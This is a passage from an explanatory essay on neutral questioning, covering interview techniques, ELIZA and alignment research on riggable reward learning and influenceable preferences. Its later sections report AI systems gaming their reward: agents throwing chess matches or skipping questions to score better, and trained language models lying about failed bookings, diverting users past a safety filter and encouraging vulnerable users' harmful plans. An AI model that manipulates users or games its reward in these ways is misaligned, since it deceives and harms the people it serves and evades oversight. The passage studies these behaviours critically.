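| Mildly leading | Suggests an answer, but her reply gives no sign that she followed it | "Are you afraid he'll fall again?" ("No, it's the phone.") |
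| Strongly leading | Strongly suggests an answer, so that a reply in line with it is open to doubt | "You must be terrified for him." ("I suppose I am.") |
| Other | Encourages her to continue, or talks about the interview itself | "Mm-hmm." |

Raters go through a transcript line by line and check whether each of the interviewer's remarks took its content from the interviewee, presupposed anything she had not said, or passed judgment on her. They then read her reply for signs that she followed the interviewer's suggestion. Finally, they count the remarks in each category. Cairns-Lee and colleagues recommend using more than one rater, at least one of whom knows Clean Language well, and discussing borderline cases.

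Cairns-Lee and colleagues demonstrate this on an interview about anger that a well-known research textbook had printed as a model of open-ended interviewing. The interviewee had described being angry with her grandmother. Of the five questions they rated, one was contextually clean, one was mildly leading and three were strongly leading. One strongly leading question was "Do you ever talk back?", to which she answered "Sometimes". She had not mentioned talking back, and had earlier said that she knew how to keep her mouth shut. The mildly leading question assumed that she got angry with other people too. Cairns-Lee and colleagues suggest instead repeating that she gets mad at her grandmother and then asking, "and what happens with other people?"

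They also cite a review of studies by experienced Clean Language interviewers, in which about 90% of what the interviewers said was clean and about 10% was leading. This suggests that practice can make leading remarks rare. But Lawley, who co-wrote the review, also helped develop the rating scale, and interviewers who learned the method from its advocates should score well on a scale based on that method. The contrast with the textbook extract is even weaker evidence, because Cairns-Lee and colleagues chose that extract to show what can go wrong.

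The rating also measures what a question contains better than how it affects the answer. Cairns-Lee and colleagues accept that nobody can know what a person would have said to a different question, so raters have to infer the question's influence from the reply. A daughter who really is terrified may give the same reply as one who gave in to the suggestion, and telling them apart would take an experiment like Loftus's. The rating is still useful for comparing interviewers, and researchers have since applied it to AI interviewers.

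It also helps with editing. Suppose an assistant drafts this reply to the daughter's remark about lying awake: "How worried are you about leaving him at risk in that house?" The question presupposes worry and risk, neither of which she has mentioned, and "leaving him" comes close to an accusation.

Changing the question to "Are you worried about him falling again?" removes the accusation and lets her say no. But the assistant is still the one introducing the worry and the next fall, so a rater would probably call the question mildly leading, or strongly leading if she just agreed. "How do his falls make you feel?" doesn't name an emotion, but it assumes that the falls cause one and that they are what keeps her awake.

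The assistant's reply, "He's fallen twice this year, and you lie awake. And when you lie awake, what happens?", is arguably clean. It repeats her own words and assumes only that something happens. She could answer that she listens for the phone, calculates nursing-home fees or thinks about her job. But the assistant has chosen to ask about her nights rather than his falls, and a rater who marks each question separately would miss that choice.

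### ELIZA and its keywords

The first program to imitate a nondirective interviewer also built its replies from the person's own words. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described it in *ELIZA* (1966). In one exchange, a user types "my boyfriend made me come here," and the program replies "your boyfriend made you come here." Weizenbaum chose a Rogerian therapist as the model because such a therapist can act as if he knows almost nothing about the world. If he says "Tell me about boats," the patient assumes he has a reason.

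ELIZA scanned each sentence from left to right for keywords. Most keywords came with instructions for a reply, and some had a rank. The program used the highest-ranked keyword it found, looked for a pattern around it, broke the sentence into pieces and inserted some of them into a stock reply. For example, "It seems that you hate me" contains the pattern "you ... me", so the program could copy the word in between into the reply "What makes you think I hate you" without any information about its meaning.

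The ranks determined what the conversation would be about. Weizenbaum printed the whole script, so we can work out how the program would have replied to the daughter. Suppose she types "I promised my father he could keep his garden." "I" has no rank and "my" has rank 2, so the program responds to "my". The script has a special pattern for "my" followed by a family member, and its first reply, "Tell me more about your family", leaves out the promise and the garden. If she types "My father fell again and the hospital computer has lost his notes," the program finds "computer", which has rank 50, and asks, "Do computers worry you?"

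When a sentence contained no keyword, the program printed a filler such as "Please go on" or brought back something the user had said earlier. When one user typed only "Bullies", it asked whether this had anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there. The program had stored her earlier sentence because it contained the word "my", though the question looks insightful. A rater would also object that the question suggests a connection she had not made.

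Weizenbaum acknowledged that the script contained some information about the world. He gave "everybody" a higher rank than "I" because he believed that people who talk about everybody usually mean someone in particular. So a user who wrote that everybody hated her could be asked whom she had in mind. He may often be right, but the question rests on his theory of how people talk. Some of his stock replies don't even sound neutral. The first one for "no" is "Are you saying 'no' just to be negative".

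ELIZA is weak evidence against trained interviewers, who understand what people tell them and don't choose replies from a fixed ranking that puts the word "computer" above "father". But it shows that repeating someone's own words is different from choosing which of them to answer, since a program can do the first almost perfectly and still impose its designer's view of which words deserve a reply.

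### When approval changes the answer

Joel Greenspoon, a psychologist at Indiana University, thought that Rogers's followers were steering their clients without asking them anything. He argued that a therapist's "um-hmm" rewards whatever the client has just said and makes it more likely to come up again, according to Behavior Analysis History's *Greenspoon, Joel*. He tested the idea in *The reinforcing effect of two spoken sounds* (Greenspoon, 1955).

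EBSCO's *Verbal Conditioning* describes an experiment in which Greenspoon asked people to say all the words they could think of for fifty minutes. After every plural noun, the experimenter murmured "mmm-hmm" to some of them, murmured a discouraging "huh-uh" to others, and made neither sound with the rest. People who heard the approving murmur said more than twice as many plural nouns. According to *Some observations on the reinforcement of verbal operants*, Greenspoon found that they couldn't report the murmur's role or the change in what they were saying.

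*The Control Of The Content Of Conversation* reported the same effect with opinions, in which people have more at stake than in plural nouns. In conversations between two people, statements of opinion were conditioned using agreement and paraphrase as rewards. This complicates Rogers's approach, because his interviewer paraphrases what people say. The conditioning findings also complicate the cleanness rating, because Cairns-Lee and colleagues list "mm-hmm" as a non-leading comment. Lamb and colleagues similarly classify "uh-huh" as a non-suggestive prompt.

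Practitioners have a good reply, which is that the murmur worked because it followed only one kind of word. An interviewer who makes the same sound after every answer gives the person no reason to say one thing rather than another. *International perspective on guidelines and policies for child custody* lists "non-contingent support" among the principles of interviewing children, meaning support that doesn't depend on what the child says. According to *Effects of the narrative elaboration technique and open-ended rapport*, the revised NICHD protocol encourages praise for a child's effort and willingness to talk. An AI assistant could follow the same rule by saying "Thank you for telling me that" after every answer, rather than only after answers about safety.

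Being even-handed is harder than intending to be, and Rogers himself did not manage it. In *Reinforcement and Nonreinforcement in Rogerian Psychotherapy* (1966), Charles Truax, a psychologist who had worked with Rogers, analysed recordings of one of Rogers's long and successful cases. Raters scored nine kinds of client behaviour, including expressing insight and talking in a style similar to Rogers's own. They also scored how empathic, warm and directive Rogers was in response. For five of the nine kinds, his responses varied with what the client did. Four of those five became more common over the course of therapy, while only one of the other four changed.

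The study covers a single client, and people may gain insight during successful therapy whether or not anyone rewards it. So it is much better evidence that Rogers responded selectively than that his responses caused the client to change. Selective responding is also less of a failure for a therapist, who wants the client to get better, than for an interviewer, who only wants to know what the other person thinks.

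Truax's method also offers defenders of technique some support. He found the pattern using recordings and ratings, which a supervisor could use to show an interviewer what she has been rewarding. The NICHD studies suggest that such feedback works while it continues. But Truax's result does rule out one version of the practitioners' case, that a sincere and skilled interviewer can be trusted to know that she is neutral.

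### When a neutral question does not fit

Greenspoon and Truax argued that nondirective interviewers are less neutral than they seem. Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad raised the opposite problem, that an interviewer can be so neutral that people misunderstand the question.

Schober and Conrad reported their main experiment in *Does Conversational Interviewing Reduce Survey Measurement Error?* (1997). Professional interviewers asked questions from three large government surveys, and people answered on behalf of characters in fictional scenarios, so the researchers knew the right answer to every question. Half the interviewers used a strictly standardised method, leaving people to interpret the questions themselves. The others worked conversationally, reading out each question and then explaining the official definitions in their own words whenever that seemed useful.

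Conrad and Schober, in *Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality*, give the example of someone who has bought a lamp and is asked about furniture purchases. The survey has a definition that settles whether a lamp counts, but a strict interviewer may only say "Whatever it means to you." That reply doesn't push the person towards either answer, but when a scenario fitted the question badly, people were right only 28% of the time with strict interviewers, compared with 87% with conversational ones. When it fitted easily, the figures were 97% and 98%.

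How much this matters depends on how often questions fit badly. If they fit badly in one case in ten, accuracy based on these figures would be about 90% for strict interviewing and 97% for conversational interviewing. If they fit badly in half of cases, it would be about 63% and 93%. The care example looks more like the second case, since families differ in who lives with whom, who pays and who decides. But the conversational interviews took roughly three times as long.

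Supporters of strict rules worried that interviewers who speak freely would let their own views influence the answers. If that happened, answers collected by the same interviewer would be more alike than they should be. In *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?*, West, Conrad and colleagues (2018) looked for this similarity in a national face-to-face survey. They found that conversational interviewing improved the answers. Increases in similarity were infrequent and small, and did not cancel out the improvement.

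So the practitioners have to give up the idea that saying less is always more neutral, but they can still claim that people can learn to ask well. The conversational interviewers had also learned a technique, which was to explain what the question meant and leave the answer to the respondent.

That division of labour is harder to keep up when the question is about values, because what matters to a daughter has no official definition, as furniture does in a government survey. If she asks whether "safe" includes being happy, an assistant that says yes changes what she will say about safety, and one that says "Whatever it means to you" leaves unclear what her answer means. The assistant can instead ask, "What does 'safe' include for you?" and record her definition along with her answer. If she asks whether the question is about what she wants or what her father wants, the assistant can tell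 her, because that depends on what it was trying to ask.

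## The view that neutrality depends on the asker's incentives

Rogers, Lamb and the Clean Language interviewers assumed that anyone using the techniques they taught would want to know the answer. Someone who prefers one answer can use the same techniques selectively, for example by saying "Tell me more about that" only when a daughter mentions her father's falls. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems act on what people want, therefore tend to judge a question by what the asker stands to gain. On their view, an asker is neutral if no answer benefits it more than another.

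Commercial interest is the obvious source of such a gain, but the way an assistant is scored can also create one. Suppose a developer scores an assistant on how well it delivers whatever care a family says it wants. A nursing home place takes one phone call to book, while good care at home takes weeks to arrange and often falls through. The assistant will score better when families ask for nursing homes, so anything it does that leads them to ask will raise its score, even though nobody told it to favour nursing homes.

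In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analysed this problem mathematically for a system that learns its reward function while already trying to score well under it. Such a system can learn from a person's answer, but it can also gain by influencing that answer. They describe an algorithm that nominally asks a user for a secret password. Because it earns reward indirectly when the user enters the right password, it has a reason to give the user the password while asking for it.

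### A child asks about a career

The main example is a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent, who always gives a definite answer, and adopts whichever career that parent names. Banking is easier to succeed in, so the child would score 10 under the banker reward function R_B and 1 under the doctor reward function R_D. The child wants to score as highly as possible under whichever reward function it ends up with.

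Whether the child can ask neutrally depends on what it already believes about its parents. Armstrong and colleagues work through three possibilities.

| What the child believes | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, whatever the other would say | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
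| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

In the first case, there is a fact about which career is right, and both parents know it. The child can find out by asking either of them, and it can't change the fact. A learning process is uninfluenceable if its result depends only on facts like this, which the learner cannot alter. In symbols, there must be a fixed rule P(R | μ) such that

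P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Here h is the history of what the child has done and heard, μ is a possible world, and the sum runs over all possible worlds. P(μ | h) is the probability of each world given that history. P(R | μ) is the probability that R is the right reward function in that world, and it doesn't depend on what the child does. The child's choices appear only in h, so they can affect what the child knows but not which career is right.

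The second case has no such rule. In one possible world, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child who asks the mother becomes certain of R_B, and the formula can only give that certainty if R_B is right in every world where she says "banker", including this one. By the same reasoning about the father, R_D must also be right in this world. They can't both be right, so the child's choice of parent partly decides its career. But the child can't use that choice to make banking more likely, because both parents are equally likely to recommend it.

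In the third case it can. The child knows what each parent will say, so it asks its mother and collects 10. Armstrong and colleagues call this process riggable and say it isn't really learning, because the child chooses its career by choosing whom to ask.

Even a smaller difference between the parents than in the third case gives the child an incentive to choose which one to ask. Asking a parent who says "banker" with probability p is worth 10p + (1 − p), or 1 + 9p. Asking a mother who says "banker" 70% of the time is therefore worth 7.3, and asking a father who says it 40% of the time is worth 4.6. So when the child can ask only one question, the process is unriggable only if both parents are equally likely to say "banker", and uninfluenceable only if they never disagree.

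An assistant that interviews the daughter faces a similar choice, but between questions rather than parents. If it expects her to answer "nursing home" after a question about her nights and "at home" after a question about his garden, and it gains more from the first answer, it has a reason to ask about her nights.

### Why no question can shift the expected result

To define an unriggable process in general, Armstrong and colleagues average the reward functions that the learner might end up with, weighting each by its probability after a history h. They call this average e(h). For a child torn equally between the two careers, it is ½R_B + ½R_D, a reward function that pays half of what each career pays. The process is unriggable if

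Σ P(h′ | h, π) × e(h′)

has the same value for every policy π that the learner could follow. The sum runs over every complete history h′ that could follow from h. So the learner can choose any plan it likes, but on average it will end up with the same reward function.

The definition implies a simpler condition on each step. For every action a that the learner could take after h,

e(h) = Σ P(o | h, a) × e(h, a, o)

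where o is what the learner observes next. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game is the usual example, because each bet can make her richer or poorer, but no bet changes how much she should expect to have afterwards.

In the second case above, the child starts at ½R_B + ½R_D. Asking the mother takes it to R_B half the time and to R_D the other half, which averages to the starting point. Asking the father gives the same average. The condition holds for every available question, so asking several in a clever order wouldn't help either.

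An uninfluenceable process always has this property, for a reason that applies to any honest inquiry. The child may expect to change its mind, but not in a particular direction. If it could predict that its mother's answer would, on average, make it more confident about banking, it should already be more confident.

When a process is riggable, the learner may choose an action that is worse under every goal it is considering. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother costs 1 point whichever career turns out to be right. Asking the father is then better by a point under either career. The child still asks its mother, because it would get 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker and only 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues proved that a learner with an unriggable process never gives up reward with certainty in this way, and that any riggable process would produce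 such a sacrifice under some relabelling of its reward functions.

### Throwing a chess match

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin flip decides which side an agent will play in a chess match. On heads it plays white and its reward function gives it 1 if white wins, and on tails it plays black and its reward function rewards it if black wins. But before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins.

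If the agent makes the swap, it will play white when it is rewarded for a black win and black when it is rewarded for a white win. It has good reason to do this, because losing a chess match on purpose is much easier than winning one. The process is still unriggable, since the chance of ending up with the reward function for white is 50% with or without the swap, but the agent now tries to lose every match. The economic theory of Bayesian persuasion covers a related case, in which someone can choose what another person learns but can't shift that person's average belief.

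A care-finding service could do something similar by swapping the two boxes on a form. If half of families want care at home and half want a nursing home, every record will be wrong but the totals will still be correct, so an auditor who checked only the totals would not catch the swap. The service would gain from it if families tended to want whichever kind of care was scarce in their area.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and Armstrong and colleagues proved a partial converse. Any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, with a large enough set of possible worlds, that gives the same expected reward function after every history. In their example of the child whose parents answer independently, the right reward function becomes 1½R_B − ½R_D in the world where both parents would say "banker", and ½R_B + ½R_D in the worlds where they disagree. If the mother says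 "banker", these two functions average to R_B, as they should.

The two processes in this theorem have the same expected rewards, so they also have the same best behaviour. An agent with the uninfluenceable version of the chess process would therefore also lose its matches on purpose. The "fact" it was learning about would be an odd mixture of winning and losing that nobody had in mind. So being uninfluenceable protects people only if they would accept the rule connecting the facts to the reward function.

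### The message in the envelope

Armstrong and colleagues offer a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose someone tells a new agent to pursue the goal written in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't change that goal, so it can only find out what it is. If the goal is instead whatever will be in the envelope in an hour, the agent can write its own. Their remedy is to use the goal that would have been in the envelope then if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but it gains nothing, because that message isn't evidence of what would have been there otherwise.

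To apply this formally, a designer picks a default policy π and defines the right reward function in each world as the one the original process would have produced under π:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h)

In the daughter's case, the default might be a conversation with her sister without the assistant. The assistant would then try to find out what the daughter would have said in that conversation, and it could not raise its score by changing what she says now.

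They tested the idea with a simulated agent on a grid of twelve squares. The father is one square west of the agent's starting point, the mother two squares east, a pile of money directly north and a stethoscope directly south. Reaching the money earns a banker a reward of 10, reaching the stethoscope earns a doctor a reward of 1, and every move subtracts 0.1. The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square. Until it asks, its reward function is an equal mix of the banker's and the doctor's.

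A standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it asks. A counterfactual agent has a default policy of going straight to the mother, so for it the right career is whatever she would say. Armstrong and colleagues trained both agents by trial and error, and also scored the standard agent's behaviour by the mother's answer.

| What the parents would say | Best plan for the standard agent | Its score by its own reckoning | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
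|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, each answer equally likely | Ask the father and do as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, each answer equally likely | Ask the father and do as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent asks a pointless question. It knows its mother will say "banker", but it gets full credit for banking only after she says so. Asking her makes the trip five moves long instead of one. The loss is small, and the agent still ends up with the right career. But an observer who saw it consult its mother would think it was deferring to her, when it was only asking to get the answer that gave it the most credit.

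The second row is more worrying for anyone who designs an interviewer. The agent knows that both parents would say "doctor" and that it can earn very little by asking, so it avoids them both and goes for the money. By its own estimate, it earns half of 10 minus the penalty for one move, or 4.9. Judged by the mother's answer, it incurs the penalty and achieves nothing. An assistant in this position would never ask the daughter whether her father could stay at home. A rater using the cleanness scale would find nothing wrong with the transcript, because the scale only rates what the interviewer said.

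The third row shows the unriggable process, in which neither parent is more likely to give the profitable answer. The agent asks its father because he is nearer. It averages 5.2 when he agrees with the mother and −0.3 when he disagrees, or 2.45 overall. Here the agent goes wrong because one source is more convenient, and a system could make the same mistake by asking whichever family member replies fastest.

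The score of 2.45 depends on the researchers having chosen the mother as the authority. If they had chosen the father, the same behaviour would have scored 5.2. The counterfactual method prevents the agent from choosing its own authority, but a designer still has to choose one, and that choice is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described.

Armstrong and colleagues admit that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent can influence the modifications. Yet one of the main reasons to keep people involved is to let them correct a badly specified goal. A developer who wants an uninfluenceable process has to get a great deal right in advance and then leave the process alone, which is hard to imagine for a product that the company updates every few weeks. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that researchers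 look for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to change.

The other limit is that a designer has to define "asking" and "parent". An agent that gains from one answer will also gain from a loose definition of what counts as asking. For example, the assistant might show the daughter photographs of a nursing home and record how long she looks at each, or it might ask a brother who hasn't visited since 2019.

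### An asker that shares the person's goal

Another approach is to give the asker the same goal as the person it is asking. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot both receive the reward given by the human's reward function. That function depends on a parameter θ, which the human knows, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. Both score better if the robot learns θ, so nobody has to instruct the robot to learn or the human to teach.

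In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items while the robot watches. Then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Fifty of each is worth 50 whatever θ is, and 90 paperclips are worth 90θ, so the robot should make only paperclips if θ is above 5/9.

If the robot considers every value of θ equally likely and learns nothing, its best option is to make 50 of each. If it learned θ exactly, its reward would average about 68, so it gains a lot from an accurate answer. It can't gain by persuading the human that she likes paperclips, because its reward depends on what she actually likes.

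The example also shows that a good answer depends on how the listener will interpret it. Suppose θ is 0.52, so the human slightly prefers paperclips. Acting alone, she would make two paperclips. If the robot assumed she had made what she liked best, it could infer only that θ was above 0.5, and it would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, and the robot understands that she is nearly indifferent, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 on her own two items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. Similarly, a daughter who slightly prefers care at home might do better to say that she is torn.

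All of this depends on θ staying the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it as one of a set of "static reward parameters", fixed before either player moves. The robot can't manipulate the result by changing θ, because nothing it does affects θ. If the daughter's values were also fixed and the assistant couldn't change them, an assistant with the right incentives would have no reason to interfere with them.

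### When the questions can change the values

Two members of that team, Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell, later worked on *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which drops this assumption. The paper lets θ change over time, partly in response to the system's own actions. Here θ stands for a person's whole cognitive state, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, so the same action can score well under the person's current reward function and badly under the one she had last month.

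In their simplest example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first one scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that scores +100. A system that maximizes the sum of these scores will always convert him, because by the third turn the total is higher than if it had left him alone. By ordinary standards the system has the right incentive, since it is rewarded only for giving Bob what he wants at the time.

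An interviewer could be in the same position. Suppose the daughter cares most about her father's garden, which makes her hard to satisfy. Suppose also that ten questions about falls would make her content with a good nursing home. An assistant scored on her satisfaction would gain by asking those questions, and its record of what she wants would be accurate by the end.

Carroll and colleagues show that the natural remedy, holding the system to what the person wanted at the start, can also go wrong. If Bob already believes the conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep him believing them and will convert him back if he changes his mind, which they call lock-in. They also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet even though he would hate the life. A system that followed his original wishes would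 push him into poetry and keep him there while he was miserable.

Judging everything by the person's final preferences gives the system even more freedom, because her earlier objections no longer count. Carroll and colleagues think that standard RLHF resembles this objective, since annotators rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them. Planning only one step ahead removes some incentives to influence people, but not all. Clickbait, for instance, gets clicks immediately but loses the site its readers' trust later.

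They compare eight possible objectives and find that each one either encourages influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be much use. One of the cautious ones resembles the counterfactual remedy, because it uses the preferences people would have had if the system had never acted. This avoids locking anyone in, but it also rules out helping people improve their preferences beyond what would have happened anyway. If a good question makes the daughter realise she has been planning around her brother's convenience, an assistant built this way would have to keep serving the preference she had before she noticed.

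Another objective allows influence only when every version of the person would be at least as well off, by that version's own standards, as if the system had done nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this condition. Carroll and colleagues suggest that such a result may be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system at all.

No formula is likely to settle the matter, because the numbers in Bob's case could equally describe someone who dreads the idea of counselling, tries it, and then values every session. Most people would object to the influence in Bob's case and welcome it in the other. To tell the two apart, someone has to judge which changes are legitimate.

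More recent proposals try to limit influence without ruling it out. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that alignment methods still tend to treat preferences as fixed, and that a system tied to a user's past preferences will suit her less and less as her circumstances change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes caps on how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both in a single step and in total. It measures these shifts against how her preferences would have developed under a baseline policy. In education, the baseline might be a human tutor. For a care assistant, it could be a social worker, the user's sister or nobody, and the assistant's measured influence would be different in each case.

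### Models that learn to steer their ratings

Bob and the child are invented, so they don't show whether real models respond to such incentives. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model already trained to avoid harmful answers, and repeatedly retrained it on the conversations with the best and worst ratings.

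In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model told them about the error, and within a few rounds of training it learned not to mention it. Sometimes it lied that the booking had gone through, and sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

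Williams and colleagues then used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model being trained stopped lying but learned to divert users from booking instead. A filter can catch a false statement fairly easily, but a question about the weather looks like ordinary consideration for the traveller, and its wording doesn't show that the model asks it because bookings fail.

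In another setting, users described a personal problem, such as the temptation to take drugs, as they might to a therapist. The researchers made some users gullible and likely to reward encouragement, while the others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful plans, while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who tested the model on typical users would probably not notice this, and standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect it.

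Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, and the model almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. They note that such reasoning may not reflect how a model really reaches its answer. This makes it hard to judge a question's purpose by asking the model why it asked. The training history is better evidence, because it shows which replies were rewarded.

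All the users in these experiments were simulated, mostly by another copy of the same small model. The models are now old, and Williams and colleagues concede that one of their settings was unrealistic. But they found the same pattern in larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, and cite a concurrent study with real people that found similar effects in lower-stakes tasks. So the experiments are good evidence that this kind of training can produce manipulative questions, but weak evidence about how often commercial assistants ask them.

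A model may also learn to exploit the reward model that stands in for people in RLHF. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that superficial features of an answer, such as wordiness, had an average correlation of +0.36 with reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. An assistant trained on such scores is rewarded for doing things that people slightly dislike, even if it never influences anyone's opinion.

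Economists who study feedback have often focused on the person answering, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that reward truthful reports. Those schemes don't help when the asker has a reason to distort the answer.

### What good incentives leave open

An asker that gains nothing from one answer over another has no reason to choose a question for the answer it favours. Good incentives can therefore make a question non-directive in purpose, as long as the asker can't gain by reversing answers, as in the chess example, or by changing what people want, as with Bob. This standard would rule out the nursing-home company, which kept whichever fair question led to the most bookings.

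Good incentives do much less to make a question's content neutral. The robot's only goal in the office-supplies game is to give the human what she wants, but every value of θ describes a trade-off between paperclips and staples. If she would rather have a stapler that doesn't jam, the robot can't find out, because its designers left that possibility out. Similarly, an assistant that fully shares the daughter's goals could still ask how soon her father needs to be somewhere safe, if nobody had built it to consider that he might already be safe.

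Having no stake in the answer doesn't guarantee that an asker's question will be neutral in effect. Pew had no obvious stake in whether Americans favoured assisted dying, but its two wordings of the question produced different answers.

Supporters of the incentives view can reasonably reply that an asker who gains from accuracy has reason to find and remove such effects. The robot gets more reward when it knows θ, so it should prefer a question that reveals θ to one that distorts the answer. This reply works when a mistake eventually shows up, as it would if the human complained about 90 unwanted paperclips. It works less well when the question changes the person. Suppose a charity's assistant, which has nothing to gain, spends twenty minutes asking the daughter about falls, and she becomes more frightened and chooses a nursing home. If she is still frightened a month later, she will tell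 the assistant that it understood her correctly.

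## The view that guidance should be disclosed because it cannot be removed

An asker with nothing to gain can still change what the daughter wants, so some people have given up on neutrality as the goal. They think an assistant should help her work out her values, tell her how it is doing so, and give her a real chance to object.

The argument starts from research on how the arrangement of options affects what people choose. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein imagine a school cafeteria director who learns that where she displays a food affects how much of it children take. She could arrange the food to make the children healthier, to make the most money, or at random, but she has to put it somewhere. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that no arrangement of choices is neutral. They argue that since somebody must arrange the choices, that person may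 as well try to make people better off, provided that everyone can still easily choose something else.

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch replied in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010) that although something will always influence people's choices, this does not entitle anyone to influence them on purpose. They worry most about nudges that work through flaws in people's reasoning, because these take away some of a person's control over her own deliberation, while offering her reasons does not. If a company's assistant brings up falls to get the daughter thinking about nursing homes, somebody has steered her. Nobody has steered her if she is thinking about falls because an ambulance passed her that morning, even if she gives the same answer.

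Hausman and Welch are right about this. If they were wrong, the nursing-home company could defend its favourite question by pointing out that every website has to ask something. Thaler and Sunstein partly answer this with John Rawls's rule that an institution should not adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. But a company can be willing to defend a question in public and still never tell the woman answering it why it was asked. The disclosure view is stricter because it requires the company to tell her during the conversation.

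### Approximating neutrality

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, make a related argument about how AI systems discuss politics. An answer that avoids both left and right takes a moderate position, which is also political. A system that stays silent helps whichever side is already stronger. The ideal of neutrality itself favours some values, such as tolerance and civility. A model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer to an individual user, even without the biases from training data and human feedback.

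They also doubt that anyone could confirm that a system was neutral, because consequences are uncertain and nobody can fully observe intentions. The doubt about consequences seems too strong for questions, since Pew could measure how far one wording moved a group of respondents even though it could not observe their thoughts.

Fisher and colleagues still think developers should get as close to neutrality as they can, and they describe eight ways to try. Four apply to a single answer, three to a whole system, and one to all the systems people use.

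| Technique | What happens | A cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The system declines to answer | People may go without information they need, such as what their rights are |
| Avoidance | The system offers a related fact instead | Stating the current school budget can look like approving of it |
| Reasonable pluralism | The system presents every reasonable view | Somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, and the answers get long |
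| Output transparency | The system takes a side and labels the answer as biased | The answer can still do harm |
| Uniform neutrality | The system treats all users and comparable topics alike | It can't adapt to a person's circumstances |
| Reflective neutrality | The system mirrors each user's own leaning | It may entrench that leaning |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the system's leanings and their sources | The leanings remain |
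| Neutrality through diversity | Many systems with different leanings coexist | Users may get contradictory answers and not know what to make of them |

Reflective neutrality is named after the therapist's habit of repeating a patient's thought, roughly as Rogers restated his clients' feelings. For system transparency, Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would break down a model's leanings by type, such as economic and social, and describe the people who built and tested the model. They leave open who should decide what goes on the label.

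They also compared how several models from 2024 and early 2025 handled political questions. On matters of opinion, OpenAI's GPT-4o presented several views 99.3% of the time, while R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side without flagging it in about 21% of its replies. But GPT-4o labelled the replies, including its own, and agreed with human checkers only 75% of the time on a small sample. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the figures are mostly useful for showing how much models differed in the approximation they used.

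The argument that neutrality is impossible is stronger for answers than for questions. Anyone who tells a user how much the state should spend on home care takes a position, whatever the figure, but asking her what matters to her involves taking much less of one. The argument's point about silence still applies to questions, because an assistant that never mentions a grab rail favours the options it does mention.

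### Why a list of preferences may not be enough

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong thing to aim for. On this view, a developer who accepts that questions influence people but still hopes to record their preferences as accurately as possible has the wrong goal.

One reason is that a preference contains very little information. A system that knows only that a person ranks one option above another, and not why, can't tell how the person would want it to treat a new option. If the daughter prefers care at home because of the garden, she may like a nursing home with allotments, but if she prefers it because of a promise, the allotments are irrelevant. On this account, people build their preferences out of reasons and values, so an assistant has to learn about those to help.

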